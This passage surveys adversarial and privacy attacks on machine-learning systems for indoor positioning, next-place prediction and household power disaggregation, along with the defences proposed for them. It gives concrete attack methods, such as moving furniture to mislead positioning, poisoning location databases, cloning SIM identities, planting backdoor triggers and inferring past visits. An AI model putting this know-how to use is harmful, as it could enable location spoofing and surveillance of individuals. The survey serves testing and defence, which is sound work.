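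The right factors depend on the channel from the device to the access point. Only the access point can measure that channel, so FooLoc uses the access point's broadcast beacons to measure the channel in the other direction, which is nearly identical. It then searches for one set of factors that works on all the measurements from the device's location. The attacker needs a copy of the positioning model and must know where the device is.

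Xiao and colleagues first applied the factors to channels recorded in a 12 by 18 m meeting room. An untargeted attack raised one model's median error from 0.60 m to 3.30 m and another's from 0.54 m to 3.45 m. A targeted attack put the estimate within 0.75 m of a chosen spot 74.1% and 71.8% of the time, respectively. The attack was weaker without a copy of the model, and against one of the two models it did only about as well as random factors with three times the range.

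They then transmitted the altered signals in a corridor, using software-defined radios. The targeted attack put the estimate within 0.3 m of a spot 1.8 m away in 65.7% of cases for one model and 77.5% for the other. The untargeted attack counted as successful if the error exceeded the model's usual 90th-percentile error by more than 0.3 m, and it succeeded over 99% of the time. They did not report the transmitted attack's errors in metres. Moving an estimate by 1.8 m could take a device across a wall and into a geofence, but the test does not show that somebody in the car park could appear to be at a desk.

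One possible defence is for the model to use only the ratio between antennas on each subcarrier. The factor γₖ would then cancel, since (γₖ × 2.0) ÷ (γₖ × 1.0) is still 2. However, the model would lose any location information the antennas have in common, and an attacker with several antennas could change the ratio. Xiao and colleagues did not test this defence, but a manufacturer could try it on existing recordings.

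### Hiding from the network

A phone's owner who only wants privacy needs much less knowledge. Huang and colleagues alter the phone's signal with a short sequence of numbers, which multiplies the channel estimate as FooLoc's factors do. They applied the method to channels recorded in a 4.2 by 2.9 m area of a laboratory. A random sequence, chosen with no knowledge of the model, raised the mean error from about 8 cm to over 63 cm. A sequence chosen with full knowledge of the model and the channel added only another 5 or 6 cm.

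The data rate fell from about 3.27 to 3 bits per subcarrier, a loss of 8% that few users would notice. But the protection is limited. An error of 63 cm hides which chair somebody is sitting on but still reveals that they are in the room, and the network can still identify which access point the phone is using. In the team's outdoor tests, even the strongest attack left the phone's general area visible.

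### A separate transmitter

An outsider who cannot control the phone can transmit at the same time as it does. The access point then receives the sum of the two signals, and the outsider's has travelled through a different channel. *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RAFA, an attack for this situation. The outsider estimates their own channel to the access point from overheard transmissions. Because they cannot synchronise with the phone, RAFA searches for a perturbation that works with many random delays and phase shifts.

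RAFA targeted DLoc, a positioning model that combines measurements from four access points with 16 antennas in total. It raised DLoc's median error from 1.04 m to 1.75 m, while random noise of the same maximum size added at most 8 cm. Leaving the random delays and phase shifts out of the search reduced RAFA's effect by 73.4%.

This result comes from a simulation on recorded channels, because the team did not have the mapping robot needed to collect new positioning data. In their test with real transmitters, they attacked a different model, which predicts radio channels for communication. The positioning attack also needed a strong perturbation, with about half the power of the user's signal. That ratio is roughly 40 times FooLoc's in the meeting room. A network that monitors interference would have a reasonable chance of detecting it.

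### Moving the furniture

In *Loki*, Han, Huang and colleagues attacked positioning without transmitting anything. They moved an object already in the room, such as a vase or a cabinet, by up to 10 cm. At 5 GHz, moving a reflecting surface by 1.5 cm can lengthen the reflected path enough to reverse the signal's phase. The object can then be left in place, whereas a metasurface has to change its settings continually to imitate a person.

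Finding the right spot takes more work than moving the object:

1. The attacker builds a three-dimensional computer model of the room, including the materials and the positions of the transmitters and receivers.
2. A simulator traces the radio paths and computes the channel that the positioning system would measure.
3. The simulator calculates how a small movement of the object would change the position estimate. A path that an object suddenly blocks has no useful gradient, so the simulator replaces the sudden change with a gradual one.
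4. The search moves the virtual object in the direction that increases the error, without letting it overlap other furniture. It averages over small random differences in position, material and hardware, because the computer model never matches the room exactly.
5. The attacker moves the real object to the spot that the search has found.

Han and colleagues tested four positioning models in a meeting room, a corridor, a classroom and a laboratory. An attacker with full knowledge of the model shifted the estimated position by a median of at least 1.95 m in the meeting room and 3.62 m in the laboratory. The meeting room measured only 3.53 by 2.85 m, and two random points in a room that size are on average about 1.7 m apart, so the attack made the estimate there almost useless.

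When an attacker had no access to the positioning model and trained a surrogate instead, the average shift was 2.1 to 2.5 m for three of the positioning models and 1.87 m for the fourth, which had a different architecture from the surrogate. The attack also weakened when the computer model of the room was out of date. If it left out a large item, such as a sofa, or included one that was no longer there, the median shift fell by about 1.16 m. When DLoc tracked a moving device, the median error from a single object was limited to 1.2 m, because one position of the object had to work for the whole route.

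The study measures the distance between the position estimates before and after the move, not their distance from the true position, so a move that happened to correct a mistake would count as an error. Still, shifts of two or three metres are too large for such corrections to explain most of them.

| Attack | Setting | Attacker's knowledge | Error before | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
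| Edited signal strengths | Recordings from three buildings | Full model | Mean 11.83 m | Mean 170–208 m |
| FooLoc, untargeted | Recordings from a meeting room | Full model, own position | Median 0.54–0.60 m | Median 3.30–3.45 m |
| Random change to the phone's signal | Recordings from a small laboratory area | None | Mean 0.08 m | Mean 0.63 m |
| RAFA | Simulation on recorded channels | Full model | Median 1.04 m | Median 1.75 m |
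| Loki | Real objects in four rooms | Full model, layout of the room | Not reported | Median shift of at least 1.95–3.62 m, depending on the room |

The size of the area limits the possible error, so the table does not rank the attacks by strength. It shows that a physically realistic attack can still make a room-level system fail. Loki needs no radio equipment in its final step, and a cleaner could move a vase without raising suspicion. Because cleaners also move objects in the course of their work, a tester should also measure the effect of small random movements. A system that cannot cope with those will fail even without an attacker.

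### False entries in location databases

Phones can also find their position from a public database that lists access points and their locations. The phone reports which access points it detects, and the service combines their recorded positions. Operators update these databases with reports from phones that have a GPS position. An attacker who plants a false entry can distort the estimated position of every phone that detects that access point, without going near any of them.

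If a phone detects three access points and the entry for one is wrong by 3 km, a service that averages their positions would be wrong by about 1 km. A service that takes the median would still give a position near the two correct entries, until the attacker falsified a second one. As in the fingerprint example, redundancy works if one bad value cannot outweigh several good ones.

In 2009, Nils Tippenhauer and colleagues demonstrated two attacks on Skyhook, a positioning service that Apple's iPhone used at the time. They imitated distant access points to make a nearby device appear to be elsewhere, and they inserted false positions into Skyhook's database. Access points still identify themselves with a number that another transmitter can copy, and a service that learns from the public still has to accept reports from strangers. The apps that faked Wi-Fi data for DingTalk's attendance checks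 and the cart of phones that made Google Maps show a false traffic jam exploited similar weaknesses years later.

An operator with hundreds of honest reports about an access point can outweigh a few false ones, but a new access point, or one in a quiet street, has little protection. The operator cannot simply reject large changes, because people take their routers with them when they move house. It could wait for reports from several independent phones over several days, but then the database would stay wrong for longer after a real move. To choose the delay, the operator can submit false reports about its own test access points and count how many it takes to change their recorded locations.

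### Backdoors in antenna-array positioning

Poisoned training data can also plant a backdoor in a model that uses an antenna array to locate phones. The attacker adds recordings in which the subcarriers are multiplied by a particular pattern, and labels them all with the same place, such as a server room. The trained model locates ordinary phones correctly, but it places the attacker's phone in the server room when that phone transmits with the pattern. An accuracy test on clean data would not reveal the backdoor.

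A large array does not prevent this, because a pattern sent from a single antenna reaches all 64 of the array's antennas as the same set of factors, as in FooLoc. However, a phone with one antenna cannot transmit every pattern that works in stored data. It cannot change the signal at only one of the array's antennas, for example, so a test that uses such a trigger provides little evidence about transmitted attacks. The pattern also has to remain after the processing that comes before the model. One of the processing methods Huang and colleagues use removes any overall change in strength or phase, so a trigger would have to vary across subcarriers.

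A tester can look for a backdoor by applying many smooth patterns to recordings from all over the building. A pattern that triggers a backdoor would move the position estimates to one place, while other patterns should scatter them in different directions. The tester may not try the right pattern, so the operator also needs to know who supplied the training data.

### Defences built into the model

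Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Indoor Localization With Channel State Information Tensors*, used adversarial training in a positioning system called AdvLoc. They tested it in a corridor and a cluttered computer laboratory, using data they edited after the device measured it. The laboratory results depended heavily on the test location.

| Laboratory, one-step attack at the largest budget | Error at surveyed positions | Error at new positions |
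|---|---|---|
| No attack, ordinary training | 0.47 m | 2.28 m |
| Attack, ordinary training | 2.08 m | 2.61 m |
| Attack, adversarial training | 0.70 m | About 2.32 m |

Tests at the surveyed positions suggest that adversarial training reduces positioning error by 1.38 m. At other positions, it would reduce the error by only about 0.3 m, leaving an error of more than two metres. The largest attack budget also visibly distorts the data. At a tenth of that budget, the attack added only 9 cm of error at new positions.

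Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training did not reduce the error from iterative attacks at new positions in the laboratory. It did reduce the error in the corridor, where the direct signal dominates and fingerprints are easier to tell apart. Testing only one-step attacks in the corridor would therefore have greatly overstated how well the defence works. The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which also searches for the smallest effective change, raised the ordinary model's corridor error from about 1.35 m to over 2 m, but the study did not test adversarial training against either attack.

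Han and colleagues tested adversarial training as a defence against moved furniture and compared it with adding transmitters. The average shift fell from 3.57 m to 2.85 m with adversarial training, to 2.96 m with one more transmitter and to 2.52 m with two. Extra transmitters help because a vase in one position has to disturb all the links at once. But they cost money to install, and a median error of two or three metres would still be too much for many uses.

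SENTINEL, a positioning system by Gufran, Anandathirtha and Pasricha, uses a capsule network to resist rogue access points and ordinary changes in signal strength. A normal unit in a neural network outputs one number for how strongly it has detected a pattern, while a capsule outputs several numbers that describe the pattern. The network gives more weight to capsules whose predictions agree, so one access point that contradicts the others should have less influence. An attacker can avoid such contradictions by changing many readings consistently, so that they resemble the fingerprint of another real place. Tests of a capsule network should therefore include attacks on one, several and all access points.

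### Detecting malicious access points

A system can also look for access points whose signals have changed and stop relying on them. In *Securing WiFi Fingerprint-based Indoor Localization Systems from Malicious Access Points*, Shifat, Ela and Jahan (2025) did this with a public collection of fingerprints recorded over 25 months. They selected 40 of the 620 access points and scaled the readings so that a missing signal is 0 and real signals run from 0.25 at −100 dBm to 1 at 0 dBm, which makes 1 dB equal to 0.0075.

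The detector groups recent readings by the reference point to which the system assigned them, then runs two tests on each access point:

- The variance test flags the access point if its readings at any reference point have a variance of 0.05 or more. This equals a standard deviation of about 30 dB.
- The mean-difference test subtracts the recent average from the original survey's average at every reference point. It flags the access point if even the smallest of these differences exceeds 0.005, or about 0.7 dB.

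The variance test checks for erratic signals, and the mean-difference test checks for a signal that has weakened everywhere. As written, the mean-difference formula does not respond to a signal that has become stronger.

Shifat and colleagues simulated four kinds of malicious behaviour by editing the data: no signal, random values, a fixed offset and a random offset. Detection accuracy was above 95% for each. The detector missed about 10% of access points with a fixed offset and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of honest ones. With 40 access points, a 4% rate would still mean one or two false alarms in each check.

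The researchers measured these detection rates only on 1,560 samples from the first month, and they set the thresholds on 1,560 samples from the same month. They tested the repair that follows detection over 25 months. The system predicts a flagged access point's readings from those of the trusted ones, replaces the flagged readings with these predictions in the database and in new queries, and retrains the positioning model. With half the access points malicious, this brought the positioning error almost back to its level without an attack. The result is encouraging for repair, but it does not show how many false alarms the thresholds would cause after two years of new furniture and replaced equipment.

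### Attackers, technicians and known thresholds

The tests do not distinguish attacks from routine maintenance. Shifat and colleagues use the fixed offset to represent a moved access point as well as an attack, but a real move does not change the signal by the same amount everywhere. If a technician moves an access point from the east end of a building to the west end, its signal weakens in the east and strengthens in the west. The smallest difference is then negative, so the mean-difference test does not flag the move. The signal is steady once the access point is in place, so the variance test probably does not flag it either. A legitimate software update that lowers the access point's power by 3 dB throughout the building would trigger the mean-difference test.

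The variance test can also flag legitimate equipment. If a phone at one reference point receives an access point's signal at −70 dBm half the time and not at all the rest of the time, the variance is about 0.056, just above the threshold. This could happen under normal conditions if the phone is at the edge of the access point's range.

The immediate repair may be the same whether an access point has moved or an attacker controls it, because the old fingerprints are wrong either way. Afterwards, the operator should survey a moved access point again and return it to service, but should not learn new fingerprints from one that an attacker controls.

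An attacker who knows the thresholds can mislead the system while staying well below them. In the fingerprint example with five useful transmitters, a drop of 26 dB in the first one moves a phone from A to B. An attacker could cause this drop by shielding that transmitter in A's direction only. The system would then file the phone's readings under B, where they would mix with genuine readings that are 16 dB stronger. If the two kinds are equally common, their combined standard deviation is 8 dB, far below the 30 dB that the variance test requires. B's average falls, but a single unaffected reference point elsewhere in the building keeps the mean-difference test from flagging the transmitter. Han and colleagues describe an earlier attack that put shields around access points, so this kind of interference is plausible.

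Lower thresholds would catch more attacks but produce more false alarms. Counting how many reference points have changed, in either direction, would catch attacks that leave one point unaffected. It would also detect access points that had really been moved, which the operator could check against the maintenance records. If an access point's signal has shifted and no technician has worked on it, someone should inspect it.

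## Testing predictions of where people will go

Next-place prediction uses past positions as well as the current one, so false positions recorded last month can cause an error today. The history is also private, and the predictions can expose it. Testers therefore need to measure how easily an attacker can change the predictions and how much the predictions reveal about past visits.

### False trips in a transition table

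The simplest predictor is a Markov model, which counts how often people go from each place to every other. Suppose a woman's phone has recorded ten departures from work.

| Next place | Trips recorded | Share | Share after five false gym trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 7 | 70% | 47% (7 of 15) |
| Gym | 3 | 30% | 53% (8 of 15) |

The model predicts that she will go home. Adding four false trips to the gym produces a tie, and a fifth makes the gym the top prediction. An attacker who can relabel existing trips needs to change only three, because each change lowers the count for home by one and raises the count for the gym by one. If her heating system relies on the prediction, she will come back to a cold house on seven evenings out of ten.

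Pooling data makes this attack harder. Suppose a provider combines the records of 1,000 employees with the same habits and counts types of place instead of addresses. If the table holds 7,000 trips home and 3,000 to the gym, the attacker needs 4,001 false gym trips to outnumber the trips home. A hundred fake accounts could supply these by reporting about 40 trips each, and the error would affect everybody.

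Pooling protects predictions only for places that many people leave. If the database holds a single departure from a small clinic, two false trips change the prediction for that clinic, even if there are millions of trips elsewhere. With the same data, a more detailed model bases each prediction on fewer trips. A model that uses the last two places might have only four records of the woman leaving work after coming from the nursery. If three of those trips went home and one went to the gym, three false trips to the gym would change the prediction.

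An attack and a new habit can look the same in the table, since joining an exercise class would add the same five trips. Giving recent trips more weight helps the model adapt, but it also helps the attacker. If each of the original ten trips counts as half a trip, the totals are 3.5 and 1.5, and the attacker needs three false trips to change the prediction instead of five. An attacker who can fake the phone's current position doesn't need false trips, because the model then looks up departures from the wrong place.

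### Faked journeys in a 5G network

The 5G standards include a component called the Network Data Analytics Function, which can predict where a phone will connect next. The network can then reserve capacity and prepare nearby servers before the phone arrives. A wrong prediction wastes that capacity, and the phone may switch base stations too early or too late, or switch to the wrong one. The user may notice a slow or interrupted connection.

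In *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (2024), Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues simulated five days of movement on the layout of an Indian network, with 10,000 phones each for office workers, taxi drivers and street vendors. They trained prediction models on four days and tested them on the fifth, counting a prediction as correct only if it gave both the right base station and the right length of stay. Accuracy was 75.2% for office workers, 44.8% for taxi drivers and 37.6% for vendors.

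The attacker in this study copies a SIM card's identity so that two devices look like one subscriber. The devices stay near two different base stations and take turns connecting. The network records a single phone jumping back and forth, sometimes faster than anyone could travel.

With 100 such devices, accuracy in the office workers' test fell from 75% to 40%. Groups of five or ten devices sharing an identity reduced accuracy less, because more of them were idle at any moment. Carrying phones along a street, as Simon Weckert did to fool Google Maps, had little effect and slightly raised accuracy in the taxi drivers' test, because the carried phones moved more predictably than the taxis.

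Al Atiiq and colleagues found no noticeable change in prediction accuracy for legitimate phones. The average fell to 40% because it included the fake phones' many unpredictable connections. In the data used to test the filter, 200 paired devices produced 142,560 connections, compared with 110,811 from all 10,000 office workers. An operator could avoid this distortion by calculating accuracy for each subscriber first and then averaging the results. Fifty fake subscribers among 10,000 would then lower an average of 75% by less than half a percentage point.

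The service could later get worse for real users if the operator concluded that people's habits had changed and retrained the model on the fake journeys. The experiment showed that an attacker can create a false sign of concept drift, but it did not include retraining, so the effect on the service is untested.

The paper proposes keeping fake journeys out of the retraining data with K-means, which sorts records into groups around shared averages. This separated the paired devices because they stayed connected for the same length of time at every stop, while real users' stays varied. An attacker could vary the timing too, although longer stays would produce fewer fake connections. The paper illustrates the separation with one real phone and one fake one, and gives no false alarm rate. K-means also splits the data into the number of groups chosen in advance, here two, even when there is no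 attacker. An operator would still have to check whether the unusual group consists of clones or real users with unusual routines, such as night-shift workers. Rejecting impossible speeds would catch jumps across a city but not between neighbouring base stations.

Papers on "trajectory prediction" often concern a different task, in which a self-driving car predicts the paths of nearby vehicles over the next few seconds and an error can cause a collision. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) reports that limiting attacks to movements a vehicle could make can greatly reduce the resulting error in distance. In *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025), changing one feature of a surrounding vehicle misled predictors built on language models. Both results are weak evidence about next-place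 prediction, which depends on habits over days and weeks rather than on steering and braking.

### Reconstructing an earlier visit

An attacker can also use a prediction model to infer where someone was earlier. Suppose the attacker knows that the woman went to a pharmacy and wants to know where she was just before. For each possible place, the attacker multiplies the share of her visits that are to that place by the model's predicted probability that she would go from there to the pharmacy. Work accounts for 60% of her visits, but the model gives only a 1% chance of a pharmacy trip from there, so work scores 0.6%. A clinic accounts for 5% of her visits, with a 50% chance of a pharmacy trip afterwards, so it scores 2.5%, and the attacker concludes that she was at the clinic.

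Atrey, Shenoy and Jensen (2021), in *Preserving Privacy in Personalized Models for Distributed Mobile Services*, tested this method on Wi-Fi records from a university campus. They trained a general model on 200 students, then adapted it separately to each of 100 others. The models used a student's last two visits to predict which of about 150 buildings the student would visit next. Personalisation raised accuracy from 53.0% to 61.2%.

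The attacker was the service provider. Each student's history stayed on their device, but the provider could query the personal model and see its confidence score for every building. In the main test, the provider also knew where the student went next, the details of the visit before the missing one, and how often the student visited each building. The attack identified the missing building within three guesses 77.6% of the time. An attacker who knew neither of the two earlier visits did about as well. Success fell by only 5–10% when the attacker had to estimate the visit frequencies.

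The attack was also quick, taking 41 minutes for 100 students. Trying every combination of building, arrival time and length of stay took 82 hours. The researchers shortened the search by using the fact that one visit begins roughly when the previous one ends, and by ignoring buildings to which the model gave a very low probability.

Part of the attack's success comes from what the attacker already knows, since most students spend much of their time in a few buildings. A tester should therefore also score an attacker who ignores the model and names the student's three most visited buildings. Any improvement over that score comes from information the model leaked. The model does seem to leak some, because the attack worked better on students whose movements the model predicted more accurately (a correlation of 0.80). Making a personal model more accurate may therefore make it leak more.

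Atrey and colleagues propose a defence called Pelican, which makes the model's confidence scores less informative. For example, the model normally turns raw scores of 2 and 1 for two places into probabilities of 73% and 27%. Pelican first divides the raw scores by a small number, the temperature. With a temperature of 0.1, they become 20 and 10, and the probabilities become 99.995% and 0.005%. The order of the places stays the same, so the predictions are as accurate as before. In the tests, Pelican reduced leakage by up to 75%.

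This protection depends on the provider not knowing the temperature. In the example, the log of the ratio of the two probabilities is 10 with Pelican and 1 without it. A provider who guesses the temperature can multiply this log by 0.1 to recover the original ratio. Rounding the probabilities would prevent this, but heavy rounding would also erase the order of the less likely places, which a service needs if it offers several suggestions. A tester should try an adaptive attack that guesses a range of temperatures.

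The phone could instead send the provider a ranked list with no scores. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), attackers targeting recommendation services may see only such lists and have to rely on indirect signals, such as how the recommendations relate to a user's history. Withholding the scores makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

### Finding out who was in the training data

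Models trained on many people's data can also reveal individual visits. In *Where Have You Been?*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked models that recommend places to visit, using check-ins from the Foursquare and Gowalla apps in New York. The attacker could submit a user's ID with any location and see the model's score for every place.

To find a user's most visited place, the attacker entered 50 random locations under that user's ID and averaged the model's scores. This worked for about 30% of users in the researchers' defence tests on Foursquare data, where a random guess among 4,556 places would be right 0.02% of the time. The attack does not need the original records, so a provider that deletes its location data but keeps the model may still hold its users' home or work addresses.

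Membership inference asks whether a particular record was in the training data, for example whether a certain user had checked in at a certain clinic. Cai and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Using similar data, the attacker trains 64 models with the user's visit to the clinic and 64 without it.
2. The attacker queries each model about the clinic. The visit that came before it is unknown, so the attacker tries ten random locations at each of ten times of day, averages the scores for each time and keeps the highest average.
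3. The attacker queries the real model in the same way.
4. If the real model's score looks more like the scores from the first 64 models than those from the other 64, the attacker concludes that the visit was in the training data.

Places with few visitors were the most vulnerable, which puts patients of a small specialist clinic at risk. If only one person has ever left a place, its row in a transition table is a record of where that person went next. That row also takes the fewest false trips to change.

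The standard defence is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the model. With this defence, the model's top ten suggestions included the true next place only 4.97% of the time, down from 71%. Two methods that protected only each user's most visited place cut the success of attacks on it from 30% to 1% and reduced the model's usefulness by only about 10%. No defence protected individual visits from membership inference without an unacceptable loss of usefulness. Protecting just 30% of the user–place pairs still reduced usefulness by 20%.

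### Memorised routines

In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) measured how strongly models favour people whose data they were trained on. They trained seven models on 2,000 three-day movement records from each of three datasets. They compared each training record with unseen records that had a similar pattern of movement in different places. If a model had memorised nothing, about 10% of the training records should rank in the top tenth of their comparison group. The table shows the results for a simple neural network.

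| Dataset | Places | Accuracy of top prediction | Training records ranked in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 965 | 89.7% | 67% |
| Shanghai | 2,939 | 73.2% | 21.8% |
| Japanese urban region | 30,785 | 18.2% | 88.9% |

The Japanese figure may exaggerate the risk to individuals. With so many places and only 2,000 training records, many of the comparison records probably include places absent from the training data. The model would rate those records as unlikely even if it had not memorised anybody's routine. Still, the results give no reason to think that inaccurate models protect privacy. In Shenzhen, the least accurate of the seven models memorised the most, and a Markov model memorised too.

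People with regular, repetitive movements were generally the most exposed, because a strict routine is easier to reconstruct. Cai and colleagues likewise found it easier to extract sequences of visits from people who went to fewer places. The finding that rarely visited places are the most vulnerable concerns a different risk, that an attacker could tell whether a record was in the training data. A rare visit makes this easier.

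Kouam and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a record and tries to reconstruct the rest. Memorised records tended to take fewer guesses, although the strength of this relationship varied between datasets. The study did not measure how often an attacker with a limited number of queries would succeed.

A common way to audit memorisation is to plant an invented record in the training data and check how strongly the model favours it. This test was not a consistent guide to the memorisation of real people's records, since its result was higher than the typical result for real users in some models and lower in others. An auditor should therefore test real training records, especially those of people with fixed routines, and repeat the test after retraining because the model may then have memorised different people's records.

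### Hidden visits

Some apps protect users by reporting a region instead of an exact location. When a user visits a hospital, the app might report a region containing the hospital, a restaurant and a shop. It reports the same region when the user goes to the restaurant, so that the region doesn't reveal the hospital visit.

In *Understanding Vulnerabilities of Location Privacy Mechanisms against Mobility Prediction Attacks*, Riaz, Dürr and Rothermel (2017) tested this protection on the check-ins of 278 Twitter users, recorded over about eight months on average. For each user, they chose one type of place as sensitive. They trained a model on the first half of the user's history, including the time of day, type of day and approximate area. They then used the model to guess which place inside each region the user had visited.

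According to the abstract, the attack exposed up to 50% of sensitive visits with a precision of at least 80%, meaning at least 80% of the visits it labelled sensitive really were. The results depended on the level of protection. For places people visited daily, the attack reached 80% precision for half the users and 60% of the hidden visits when each region contained two types of place, and for 20% of users and 20% of visits when each contained eight. Hiding the past locations as well made little difference, because a model trained on regions did almost as well as one trained on exact locations.

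The attack worked best on people who rarely went anywhere else in the region. If 90% of a user's reports from the region are hospital visits, an attacker who always guesses "hospital" is right 90% of the time, however many shops the region contains. The correlation between this share and the attack's precision was 0.9. An app can therefore estimate the risk from the user's own history, and enlarge the region or withhold some reports if the share is too high. It has to keep checking, because protection that was adequate one month may not be enough after a patient starts weekly treatment.

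Another approach is to share learned features instead of places. In *Privacy-Aware Adversarial Network in Human Mobility Prediction*, Zhan, Haddadi and Mashhadi (2022) train a network to produce features that help predict the next place but make it hard to identify the user or rebuild the route. A tester should train a new identification model on those features, because the network was trained to defeat the one used during its training.

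### Language models as predictors

Researchers now also use large language models to predict where a person will go next. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) describes systems that receive a person's past and recent stays in a prompt and return the likely next location. Some predict coordinates and then look up nearby places, which makes it easier to use the same model in a new city.

Kouam and colleagues left these models out of their audit because they were not trained on the mobility datasets being studied. If the history appears only in the prompt, the model has not memorised it, and deleting it from future prompts removes its influence. But the company running the model receives the history in readable form, and false trips can affect the next prediction without retraining. A tester can add false trips to the prompt one at a time and count how many it takes to change the answer, as with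 the transition table. If a provider later trains the model on customers' movements, the model also needs the extraction and membership tests.

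## Testing household power sensing

Load disaggregation estimates how much of a home's electricity each appliance uses. Because its outputs are quantities, counting wrong labels is not enough to test it. The likely attackers are often the customers themselves, who may want to hide their routines from whoever reads the meter or lower their bills.

### Splitting one total among the appliances

At each moment t, the total x_t is the sum of the appliances' consumption:

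x_t = Σ y_tⁱ + noise

Here y_tⁱ is the power that appliance i is using. The noise includes measurement errors and any appliances the model does not track. A single total reading of 2,150 W could come from a kettle and a refrigerator or from a fan heater and a television. A kettle soon switches off, whereas a fan heater may run for hours, so models use a sliding window of readings, which moves forward through the data a little at a time.

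A sequence-to-sequence model estimates one appliance's consumption in watts at every moment in the window, while a sequence-to-point model estimates it only for the middle of the window, which then shifts forward. If a kettle uses 2,000 W and the model estimates 1,900 W, the estimate is still good enough for most purposes. If any change in the output counted as a success, nearly every attack would succeed, because almost any perturbation moves the estimate by a fraction of a watt.

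Researchers use several other measures. The mean absolute error is the average gap in watts between the estimate and the truth. For the F1 score, an appliance counts as "on" when its power is above a chosen threshold. Correlation measures whether the estimate rises and falls at the right times. Testers need more than one of these. For example, a 2,000 W kettle that runs for 12 minutes a day uses 17 W on average, so a model that never detected it would have a mean absolute error of only 17 W.

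### Who acts on the estimates

*On the Sensitivity of Deep Load Disaggregation to Adversarial Attacks* (Bousbiat, Himeur and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that showing people how much power each appliance uses can cut household consumption by up to 12%. Home automation can use these per-appliance estimates to control lights, and other software can use them to infer whether anybody is at home. Energy companies can use them for demand response, which reduces or delays consumption when demand is high. If the model's output wrongly shows that electric heating is off, the company will not try to turn it down. In the paper's example, the company loses the chance to cut a peak by 75 kW. An attacker would have to hide 25 heaters of 3 kW each to cause that loss, so an error in one home has little effect on the grid.

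An attacker may not need access to the energy company's model. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) describes a black-box attack by Wang and Srikantha, who trained a surrogate model and used it to make the wrong appliances appear active.

An insider at the energy company, or someone who intercepts the readings, could also use the estimates to learn when a family gets up, cooks and goes out.

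### One-step attacks on two kinds of model

Bousbiat and colleagues attacked both kinds of model using the one-step gradient method and full knowledge of each model. They trained the models on four months of readings, taken every 30 seconds, from one of the five British buildings in the UK-DALE dataset. They tested each appliance on one month of data. The table gives F1 scores, counting the refrigerator as "on" above 10 W and the other appliances as "on" above 500 W.

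| Model and appliance | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-point, washing machine | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Sequence-to-point, kettle | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Sequence-to-point, microwave | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Sequence-to-point, refrigerator | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, washing machine | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
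| Sequence-to-sequence, kettle | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, microwave | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, refrigerator | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The budget ε is in the model's scaled units. If one unit is 600 W, ε = 0.10 allows each reading to change by up to 60 W. At that budget, the average F1 score fell from 0.75 to 0.53 for sequence-to-point but only from 0.74 to 0.70 for sequence-to-sequence. Sequence-to-sequence may be less affected because it averages several estimates for each moment, taken from overlapping windows.

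At ε = 0.10, the sequence-to-sequence model's F1 score for the washing machine did not change, but its mean absolute error rose from 12.9 W to 51.6 W. False estimates of consumption below the 500 W threshold would explain this. Such errors would make little difference to a service that only needs to know when the machine is on, but they would spoil a monthly estimate of its running cost.

The F1 score for the microwave rose slightly under attack, which suggests that the attack was weak by this measure. A tester should repeat the comparison with an iterative attack before choosing sequence-to-sequence for its security.

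### Hiding appliances while keeping the total

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Non-intrusive Load Monitoring Privacy Invasion*, present ADV-NILM, which perturbs meter readings to protect the household. For a window of readings X and an appliance's true consumption Y, it looks for the perturbation E that makes the model's total error as large as possible:

maximise ‖f(X + E) − Y‖₁, with every |e_t| ≤ δ and Σ e_t = 0

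The subscript 1 indicates the sum of the errors' absolute values. The first condition limits the change to each reading, and the second keeps the window's total energy the same so that the bill stays correct.

To simplify the search, He and colleagues use the Jacobian J, a table showing how much each output changes when each input rises slightly:

f(X + E) ≈ f(X) + J·E

They assume that the model is nearly right before the attack, so they look for the E that makes J·E largest. Suppose a window has two readings, and the rows of J are (0.5, −0.3) and (0.2, 0.1). Raising both readings by 10 W changes the outputs by 2 W and 3 W, or 5 W in total. Raising the first and lowering the second by 10 W changes them by 8 W and 1 W, or 9 W in total. The stronger perturbation also sums to zero, so requiring the readings to keep the same total does not weaken this attack.

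ADV-NILM starts from a random perturbation and improves it over about five steps, subtracting the average after each step to keep the sum at zero. As written, the algorithm does not scale the result back to the limit δ afterwards, so a tester should check that the finished perturbation is within δ.

He and colleagues tested it on UK-DALE and on REDD, a set of recordings from American homes. The table shows the results with the zero-sum rule and δ = 0.1.

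| Dataset and appliance | Mean absolute error before | Error after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDD, dishwasher | 19.8 W | 25.9 W | 0.89 | −0.05 |
| REDD, refrigerator | 37.4 W | 56.3 W | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| REDD, washing machine | 12.4 W | 882.2 W | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| REDD, microwave | 27.0 W | 35.6 W | 0.38 | −0.03 |
| UK-DALE, dishwasher | 22.5 W | 58.4 W | 0.92 | −0.14 |
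| UK-DALE, refrigerator | 25.1 W | 32.8 W | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| UK-DALE, washing machine | 9.6 W | 420.6 W | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| UK-DALE, microwave | 8.5 W | 30.7 W | 0.46 | 0.36 |

The average error rose from 24 W to 250 W on REDD and from 16 W to 136 W on UK-DALE, but washing machines caused most of the increase on both datasets. Without them, the average rose from 28 W to 39 W on REDD and from 19 W to 41 W on UK-DALE.

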